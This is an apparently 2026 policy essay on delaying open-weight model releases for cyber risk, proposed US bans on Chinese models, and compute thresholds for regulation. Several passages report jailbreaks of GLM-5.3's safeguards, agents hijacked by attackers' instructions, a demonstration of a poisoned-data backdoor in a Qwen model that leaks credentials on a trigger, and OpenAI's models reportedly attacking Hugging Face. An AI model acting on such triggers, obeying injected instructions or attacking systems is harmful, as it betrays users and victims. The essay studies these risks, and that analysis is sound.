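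AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview represented. Less than five months later, GLM-5.3 came close on at least one test, ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, ran the comparison. Estimates of GLM-5.3's overall lag on cyber tasks range from around four months to six or seven. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* attributes the lower estimate to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and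 the higher one comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch.

These figures suggest that an open equivalent of a model at the closed frontier will appear roughly four to seven months later. They are less useful to Z.ai, which was already behind the closed frontier and needed to know its lead over other open developers. That lead is probably shorter. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, about ten weeks after GLM-5.3, and early test results suggested that it might be better at hacking. If Z.ai had waited four months, Moonshot's release could have ended the benefit to defenders a little over halfway through the delay.

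### What a delay buys

Suppose that defenders begin repairing weak systems when a developer gives them early access, and that half of the remaining weak systems are repaired every h months. The share still exposed after a delay of d months is

exposed share = 2^(−d/h)

If h is two months, a four-month delay leaves 25% exposed. If h is eight months, it leaves 71%.

To weigh this against what users lose by waiting, suppose that attacks would do 100 units of harm if the model were published today, that this harm falls in proportion to the exposed share, and that users lose 10 units for each month without the open model.

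| Delay | Still exposed if h = 2 | Net gain if h = 2 | Still exposed if h = 8 | Net gain if h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 71% | 19 | 92% | −2 |
| 2 months | 50% | 30 | 84% | −4 |
| 4 months | 25% | 35 | 71% | −11 |
| 6 months | 13% | 28 | 59% | −19 |
| 8 months | 6% | 14 | 50% | −30 |

A delay of about four months is best if repair is fast, but even a one-month delay does more harm than good if repair is slow. The benefits and harms of a four-month delay are equal when h is about 5.4 months.

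Delaying an open release helps only through the repairs made during the delay. If defenders make few repairs in that time, a short wait does little to improve either of the developer's options, which are to publish despite the harm or to keep the model closed indefinitely. Slow repair is therefore a reason to publish sooner, even though it leaves more systems open to attack.

If a rival publishes an equivalent model after one month, only the repairs made in that month count, which saves 29 units when h is two. A developer that releases its own model the same day has lost 10 units by waiting. If it waits the full four months instead, it may keep losing customers for no benefit, so it makes sense to announce a delay that ends early if an equivalent model appears.

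### How fast defenders repair

The most encouraging evidence comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In early 2026 an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity and shipped fixes in Firefox 148, according to Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

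This fourteenfold increase in the monthly rate doesn't give a value for h, because nobody knows how many flaws remain in Firefox and a fix protects people only after they install it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, largely to protect users who are slow to update. Firefox is also close to a best case, with a professional security team and a new release every week. The software in a router or a factory machine may go years without an update.

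The totals for other programmes mostly count discoveries. They include Glasswing's 10,000 and Z.ai's published ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A volunteer who maintains one of those projects may now receive reports much faster than they can deal with them. In *a year to fix security*, on a personal blog, jyn argues that getting fixes onto people's machines is the hard part that remains.

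Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because the change to the code shows where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. It built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Anyone who opened the malicious web page would have had a file stolen from their computer. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project, including building a realistic test environment, cost more than $100,000.

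The same method failed against Chrome after similar spending. That is only mildly reassuring, because Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers got a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to combine two already disclosed Chrome flaws into an exploit for $20.40. Keeping source code private doesn't prevent such attacks either. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview turned eight of 21 patches for the closed-source core of Microsoft Windows into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

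Early access therefore creates a risk for people who don't update, because it produces a wave of published fixes that attackers can turn into exploits. Few attackers can do this quickly while the best models remain restricted, but an open release removes that protection. A developer planning a delay should count a system as repaired only when its owner has installed the patch, which will make h longer than an estimate based on software companies' records. Ament and colleagues recommend that companies keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and then ship them faster. Both measures would help even if no developer delayed a release.

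### Why irreversibility isn't enough

People who favour delay often point out that publication is irreversible. This gives waiting extra value, which economists call option value, but only if something useful happens during the wait.

In another invented example, publishing a model openly brings 100 units of benefit. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it also does 400 units of harm, and an 80% chance that it does no harm. Publishing now is therefore worth 100 − 80 = 20 units on average. Waiting a month loses 10 units.

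If nothing happens in that month, the developer faces the same choice as before and publishes for an average gain of 10, so waiting was a mistake. But if a test during the month reveals whether the model is dangerous, the developer publishes only if it is harmless, for an average gain of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. If the developer could recall the weights, it would have less reason to wait for the test, because it could publish immediately and withdraw the model if attacks came.

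Repairs made during the month also help, because they lower the 400 and so make publication safer even if the developer learns nothing. A delay is useful only if it leads to repairs or teaches the developer something. "We'll wait and see" is a reasonable policy if the developer is running trials with outside security teams, but a poor one if it has only moved the release date.

### Removing the offensive abilities

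If a developer could permanently remove a model's offensive abilities, it wouldn't have to delay the release. Training a model to refuse won't do this for hacking, just as it doesn't for biology. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

Leaving the ability out of training might work better, and tests of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, provide limited evidence for this. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 76.2% for the leading American models, even though it was close to them on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Moonshot trained the model on Claude's outputs, as the US government's science adviser had alleged. Those outputs would have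 contained few examples of serious hacking, because Anthropic blocks advanced offensive requests. If this explanation is right, a model can be generally strong without learning to build difficult exploits. But the accusation is unproven, and there are other possible explanations.

Even then, someone with the weights might train the missing skill back into the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A well-funded attacker could try the same with another model. Removal has worked if restoring the skill costs nearly as much as training a good hacking model from scratch, but it has only delayed the problem if restoring the skill costs a few thousand dollars.

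Removing cyber capabilities from a model also hurts defenders, who need models that can find flaws. It may be possible to keep that ability while weakening the ability to build attacks. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's later Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek. The two skills evidently don't improve at the same rate, but nobody has shown that a developer can deliberately separate them and keep them separate.

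### What Chinese developers did in 2026

In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and gave selected security partners controlled access. It also alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems.

Two weeks is very little time for repair. If work on the relevant flaws began when Mythos Preview appeared, nearly five months earlier, the delay would protect about 3% of the systems that were weak at the start. With h at two months, the share still exposed would fall from about 18% after five months to 15% two weeks later. With h at eight months, it would fall from 65% to 62%. The delay would have helped more for organisations that had no earlier access to such a model, and the tests could still have justified it if Z.ai was prepared to change its plans in response to the results.

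The journalists Ding and Anderson report that other companies later went further. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba also reduced offensive abilities, and it released its latest Qwen flagship without the weights. The early results for Kimi K3.1 Pro show why claims of reduced ability need testing, since a company can weaken a model and still publish something more capable than the best open model of the summer.

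These later restrictions followed an October 2026 proposal by China's Ministry of Commerce to ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure or government networks, or of threatening military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials consider "world-leading". It can't explain Z.ai's delay, which came two months earlier.

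A rule of this kind could make a delay much more valuable. If Z.ai waits alone, Moonshot or DeepSeek may publish an equivalent model within weeks, but if the rule binds all the leading Chinese developers, who make most of the strongest open-weight models, the nearest substitute may be many months away. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy makes its weight releases conditional on cyber risk, among other things, so it could also delay a release, but it binds only DeepSeek.

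The draft has aims besides safety. Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks cyber activity in the region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets. An export ban would keep them from foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers, and wouldn't stop anyone in China from using them.

### Whether open models help defenders more

The case for publishing at once is that far more people defend software than attack it, and most defenders will never be invited to join a restricted programme. An open model lets small companies and volunteers search their own code without sending it to anyone. It is also cheap. AISI found that, on tasks both models could solve reliably, the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models in its defence when OpenAI's models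 attacked it in July 2026. In the long run, defenders who can find flaws cheaply might eventually find them all, because a program contains a limited number. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* puts this strongly: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. If the model had made devastating attacks easy for everyone, some sign of it should probably have appeared by then.

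But a month is a short time, and attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no record with its developer. Later that month, the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report. This shows that attackers use open models, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without one. The same difficulty arises with biological uplift.

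Mozilla based its optimism on work it did with a restricted model before attackers had anything comparable. That work supports early access for defenders, and so delay, more than it supports immediate publication. The Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues better tests what happens when both sides have the same open model. The attacker needed less than two days, while the defender shipped updates weekly. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence, and an experiment on one browser can't settle it. But the attacker's advantage in this case came from the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which giving defenders a better model would do little to shorten.

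The argument for openness is strongest for the defenders whom restricted programmes leave out. If they did most of the world's repair work with downloaded models, a delay meant to allow time for repairs would slow those repairs, and a developer should publish sooner. A developer could also admit many more organisations to early access, including the maintainers of small open-source projects, and record how long each one takes to install its fixes. Those records would give a direct estimate of h before the developer decides on the next release.

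## What a ban on foreign open-weight models would prevent

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the United States can't control their release, but it could forbid American companies to use them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, compares these models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. An AI model could be harder to remove, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

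The case against a ban is that it would take cheap and useful models away from law-abiding companies, while the people most likely to do harm with them could keep using them.

### The July 2026 proposal

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that a push to ban such models was regaining momentum inside the government. The year before, officials had considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which American exports need a licence. They had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. According to the New York Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House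 bans*, senior officials also debated sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers.

On 24 July the chipmaker Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Google and others signed. The letter concedes that nobody can control weights after publication, but argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the signatories also had commercial reasons to oppose a ban. For example, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and companies that build products on other firms' models want those models to be cheap.

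Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In a statement on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban but disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A ban would have protected Anthropic from cheap competitors, which makes his opposition somewhat more credible. His alternatives deserve more scrutiny because they could also hold back Anthropic's rivals.

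The administration backed off. In August it finished a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, which explicitly exempts published open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In October the Department of Homeland Security published an order, dated 24 July, that removes DeepSeek products from civilian federal agencies but doesn't stop private companies or individuals from using them, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

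Even the House committees' November report would ban Chinese models only from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, not from all business use, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials were also considering that month whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

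### Criminals and foreign armies

Criminals can download a published model from almost anywhere, and they won't obey a rule about which models businesses may use. The House committees cite a series of attacks on South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban on use by American businesses would not have stopped these attacks.

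A ban could also have made it harder for Hugging Face to respond to the July attack by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face turned to an open model because the safeguards on frontier models had blocked its requests for help. It finished analysing the intrusion with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. Under a ban, it would have had to find another model during the attack.

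China's army can use a Chinese model whether or not American companies use it too and whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Amodei notes that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services.

A ban might still reduce both dangers indirectly by cutting Chinese developers' income, leaving them less to spend on the next model. But a company that downloads the weights often pays the developer nothing, and the House committees say that state funds and subsidised computing already help the developers sustain heavy losses. Some new licences do require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and this argument for a ban would be stronger if American customers came to provide a large share of the developers' income.

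### Insecure code and hidden behaviour

Some of the evidence against Chinese models is about apps and servers. Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek cites data that users send to China. It also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses, but the research it cites for this found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). A company can run the weights on its own machines without using the app or DeepSeek's servers.

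Tests have also found weaknesses in the models, and the Manhattan Institute has collected many of them. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation used common tricks to get round models' refusals in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models to act on a user's behalf were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow an attacker's instructions instead.

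The second result matters more to a business, because a company whose agent reads incoming email needs it to ignore commands from strangers. Refusals matter less, since a criminal with the weights can remove them anyway. Openness doesn't seem to cause the vulnerability, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the study. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) cautions that the refusal results apply only to the versions tested.

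CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned topics such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if they were irrelevant to the task. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. These results don't show that anyone intended the effect, which could be a by-product of training a model to treat some subjects differently. The code is insecure either way, but a company can check it before using it.

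Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to find. Research by Anthropic and AISI shows that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a secret trigger. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in a small Qwen model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented processor. When triggered, the model handed over a software project's login credentials. The researchers thought that almost no tools companies now run would detect this.

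Testing can easily miss a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one ordinary request in a million, a company that tests the model on 10,000 ordinary requests has about a 1% chance of finding it. An attacker who knows the trigger can set off the behaviour at will by putting it in an email or a web page that the model reads.

But ProjectDiscovery, not Alibaba, did the tampering, and anyone with modest resources could do the same to an American model. Digital signatures guard against this by showing that a file is the one the developer published, but they can't reveal a backdoor that the developer put there. A ban on Chinese models is meant to prevent that kind of backdoor, because Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence work. The Manhattan Institute, which takes the danger seriously, says there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model.

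### Dependence

American companies use Chinese models heavily, though nobody knows exactly how much. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, measures its traffic in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), citing the House committees' findings, reports that 60% of OpenRouter's American traffic in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most companies do, which would make the figure too high for the economy as a whole. However, the figure leaves out everyone who runs a downloaded model privately. Even a US government website has used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

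Heavy use of Chinese models doesn't necessarily create dangerous dependence. If Beijing cut off foreign users, the weights they had already downloaded would keep working. Those users would lose access to future versions, but would fall behind only as fast as other models improved.

A ban would also force companies to make the switch away from foreign models that its supporters fear Beijing might one day impose. Suppose switching would cost 1 unit now and m units in five years, and companies will be forced to switch then with probability p. Switching now is cheaper on average only if pm is greater than 1. If p is 20%, switching later would have to cost more than five times as much as switching now, and more still if we count the money companies save by using the foreign models in the meantime.

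For Huawei's equipment, m was probably large, because every year carriers installed more hardware that someone would later have to remove. It may be smaller for AI models, because companies that want the latest model are used to switching. Moonshot's major releases have come roughly six months apart, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). But the House committees say that replacing a model can take months of work, and that companies may not know which of their products contain one. Cursor's Composer 2, a coding model sold by an American company, is a version of Moonshot's Kimi. An inventory of such products would give a better estimate of m than a token count.

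### What replacements cost

American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to Uren. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* gives a smaller price gap for GLM-5.2, which came within one percentage point of leading American models at about one-fifth of their price.

Suppose a company spends C a year on a Chinese model, and the best permitted replacement costs k times as much. Let q be the extra yearly chance that the Chinese model causes a serious loss, H, compared with the replacement. Switching is worthwhile if

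qH > (k − 1)C

so the break-even value of q is (k − 1)C/H. The table assumes that C is $1 million.

| Price of replacement (k) | Break-even q if the loss is $100 million | Break-even q if the loss is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 5 times | 4% | 0.04% |
| 30 times | 29% | 0.29% |

For a food-delivery company, a 4% yearly chance of a $100 million loss would be a high estimate when no backdoor has been confirmed. The company can also lower that chance by taking precautions. DoorDash told the House committees that it treats all model output as untrusted and accepts only secure file formats.

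For an electricity network, by contrast, a failure could cost $10 billion, so even a 0.04% chance of one would justify paying five times as much for a model, and nobody can show that the risk is below that. The network's owner also wouldn't bear most of the cost of a blackout, so it may choose the cheap model even when that leaves the public worse off. This is a good argument for the House committees' narrower restrictions. Making companies liable for breaches, as officials considered, would deal with the same problem where the company could pay for the damage.

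### Where a government can still intervene

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The next day, as Lawfare recounts, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and no government could have shut off access to it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

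American export controls were never well suited to stopping a model that comes from abroad. The Biden administration's controls on weights covered only closed models, as Just Security notes. Z.ai is already on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may send to a company, but people can still download Z.ai's models. Other measures affect buyers, hosts or future models.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | What it leaves untouched |
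|---|---|---|
| Ban in government systems | in force for DeepSeek in civilian agencies | private use |
| Ban in sensitive infrastructure | recommended by the House committees | other businesses |
| Security duties for companies that host models | considered, not adopted | hosts abroad and private copies |
| Public disclosure of use | under discussion | use by anyone who ignores the rule |
| Limits on chips and overseas computing | in force, with new rules since November | models already published |

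Rules for companies that host models could affect many ordinary businesses, especially those that want to use the largest models. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so most small companies would rent access from a cloud provider. A government could require providers to test models and watch for misuse. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) goes further and suggests that every model, Chinese or American, should have to pass safety tests before entering the market. Such tests could catch models that are easy to hijack, but they would probably miss a well-hidden backdoor.

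### Regular American releases

The Manhattan Institute would rather give companies a reason to stop choosing Chinese models. American developers want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the institute would have them publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. Any company with servers could then host these models, and competition among hosts would push prices down towards the cost of computing.

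This would move companies from the bottom rows of the table above towards the top. Many would switch without a ban, and if a ban later became necessary, it would cost them much less. The plan also doesn't require anyone to detect a backdoor.

The institute admits that only a narrow range of models may be good enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to their developers' trade secrets. Each release would also carry the biological and cyber risks of any other open model. Developers might decide that the exemption is worth less to them than the sales they would lose. American open models already exist, including Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer, but the House committees concluded that none yet matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

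### What would justify a ban

Findings about criminals or China's army would not justify a ban on business use unless they showed that American customers were paying for a substantial part of Chinese development. A confirmed backdoor in weights that a Chinese developer had itself published would matter much more, because it would justify banning that developer's models at once. If there were signs that the state had ordered the backdoor, companies would have reason to distrust every developer under the same law.

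Short of that, a general ban would need evidence that Chinese models cause serious losses more often than the available replacements, even when companies take ordinary precautions. It would also need evidence that much of the damage falls on people outside those companies. A ban limited to critical infrastructure doesn't need such evidence, because the possible losses there are so large compared with the cost of using another model.

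## Whether training compute identifies the models to regulate

A law that puts duties on the developers of frontier models has to define which models it covers. The European Union's AI Act does this partly by training compute, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Legislators could instead have every model tested for dangerous abilities, regulate the developers that spend the most, or let officials decide case by case.

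Like a medical screening test, a compute threshold is cheap to use but makes two kinds of error. It can miss a dangerous model trained with little compute or flag a harmless one trained with a lot. A miss leaves the public unprotected, whereas a false alarm means some testing and paperwork for a developer, so a regulator should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

How often a compute threshold misclassifies models depends on what legislators want it to find. They may want the most advanced models of the day, because new dangers will probably appear there first, or every model with a particular dangerous ability, such as building working exploits. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains why these two groups diverge. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given ability with less compute and build more capable models with the same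 compute. The developer that spends the most on compute therefore gets a new ability first. By the time smaller developers reach it, the leader has more advanced models, and a threshold high enough to single out the leader misses everyone else's models with that ability.

### Counting the operations

Many developers don't publish their training compute, so researchers usually estimate it as

C ≈ 6ND

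where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, set out the reasoning. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which makes six. A model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixteenth of the European figure.

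The formula describes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards its successes. It also leaves out inference compute, so it gives the same figure whether a model replies instantly or works on a problem for an hour.

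### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how closely ability follows compute in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of ability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + β log₁₀C + period + developer + remainder

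Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of that score. The period term captures techniques the whole field adopted, the developer term captures whatever one company does better than others, and the remainder is specific to the model.

The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, so a tenfold increase raises it to 1/(1 + e^−0.79), or about 69%, and another tenfold increase raises it to about 83%. A model that starts at 10% rises only to about 20% after one tenfold increase.

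Training compute accounts for 32% of the variation between models. Period and developer together account for about a fifth, and 47% remains unexplained. Among the ten major developers, compute accounts for 45%.

After accounting for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile would get out of 41 times as much. An efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP can therefore match an inefficient one trained with 10²⁵. The efficient model's advantage over a typical one would be roughly sixfold. On a test of difficult mathematics, the gap between the same percentiles was 186-fold, which Mertens and colleagues suggest is because some developers had concentrated on mathematics. Developers might also concentrate on hacking or biology.

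Compute still gives a regulator some information because it varies even more than efficiency does. A model at the 95th percentile for compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th.

The study also found that the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP for a Google model to 2.5 × 10²¹ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. The 50-fold figure probably overstates the drop, because it appears to count only the last step in making Minitron. Nvidia trained a 15-billion-parameter model, cut it down, and then distilled the original into the smaller model. But a regulator that counts only a model's own training run would also leave out the compute used in the earlier steps.

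The data have other limitations. Many of the 809 models are adapted versions of others (770 derive from only 211 base models), so they provide less independent evidence than 809 separately developed models would. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on how much compute those models use while reasoning. Nearly all the leading models since then have been reasoning models.

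### Whether a crude measure is good enough

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." At the time, she led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere, which later presented her arguments to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. Cohere has an interest in the question, but her evidence doesn't depend on that interest.

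Her main objection is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The difference in compute is smaller, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Falcon took only about five times as much compute, but that is still enough to put the worse model above a threshold and the better one below it.

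Hooker also argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which level of compute, so any particular threshold is arbitrary. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model soon exceeded it sixfold but did not appear to pose a very different risk from earlier ones. Under a compute threshold, two models trained with the same amount of compute are also considered equally risky, even if only one has had safety training.

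*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds but calls compute "a very crude proxy for risk", because the two are linked by a chain of imperfect correlations. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, prediction correlates with ability, and ability correlates with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and compute were related to risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5.

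They still support using training compute, for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when a regulator can still ask for better security. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model. Developers can't easily game it, because with the same methods, less compute produces a less capable model. It also spares small organisations, because a model large enough to matter is expensive to train, although they estimated in 2024 that 10²⁵ FLOP cost only about $7 million. Tests of dangerous abilities are a better guide to risk, but a regulator can't run them before a model exists, and running them properly on every small model would be very expensive.

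So they would use compute only as an initial filter to determine which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine what precautions are necessary. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly argues that thresholds are a useful "pre-screen" but don't govern what happens after training.

This answers a good part of Hooker's objection. If testing clears a large but harmless model, its developer loses some time and money but can then drop the precautions. But testing corrects only false alarms. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has to test it, so the mistake may go unnoticed until someone uses the model to do harm. Heim and Koessler's defence is therefore much stronger where the most dangerous models are reliably large.

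### Finding the most advanced models

The Transformer opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that regulators should use compute to identify frontier models because the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. The strongest statistical support comes from Mertens and colleagues, who found that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

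The 80–90% figure is the share of a top model's score that the equation attributes to compute, not the share of leading models that compute ranks correctly. It is based on two models. Compute's share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

GPT-4.5's compute is also an outsider's estimate. The study uses about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times Llama 2 70B's compute. That looks too high, because Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that pre-training an even larger successor would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP if OpenAI had continued its usual pattern of growth. An overestimate of this size wouldn't overturn the result. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models, and the equation attributes a rise of 2.9 to compute, partly offset by GPT-4.5's poor efficiency. If the true compute was ten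 times lower, compute's contribution would still be about 2.1.

Mertens and colleagues checked their result by leaving out the models whose compute they had taken from such estimates, which made DeepSeek V3 the best model in the last period. Compute was again the largest contributor, adding 1.5 to the log-odds, while techniques shared across the field added 0.7. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. The study's compute figure of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP matches a calculation that uses all 671 billion. Counting only the parameters in use gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which reduces compute's contribution to about 0.5. The check therefore gives much weaker support than it seems to for the claim that compute drives the frontier.

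Compute also separates large models from one another less well than it separates large models from small ones. Among the major developers' models with above-median compute, β was only 0.47, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 61%, not 69%.

The clearest exception came after the period the study covers. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each new generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. GPT-5 was still the better model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on a scale that combines 38 benchmarks, a difference equal to about a year of normal progress at the frontier. GPT-5's score is for its "high" setting, in which it reasons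 for longer, so some of the gain came from inference compute.

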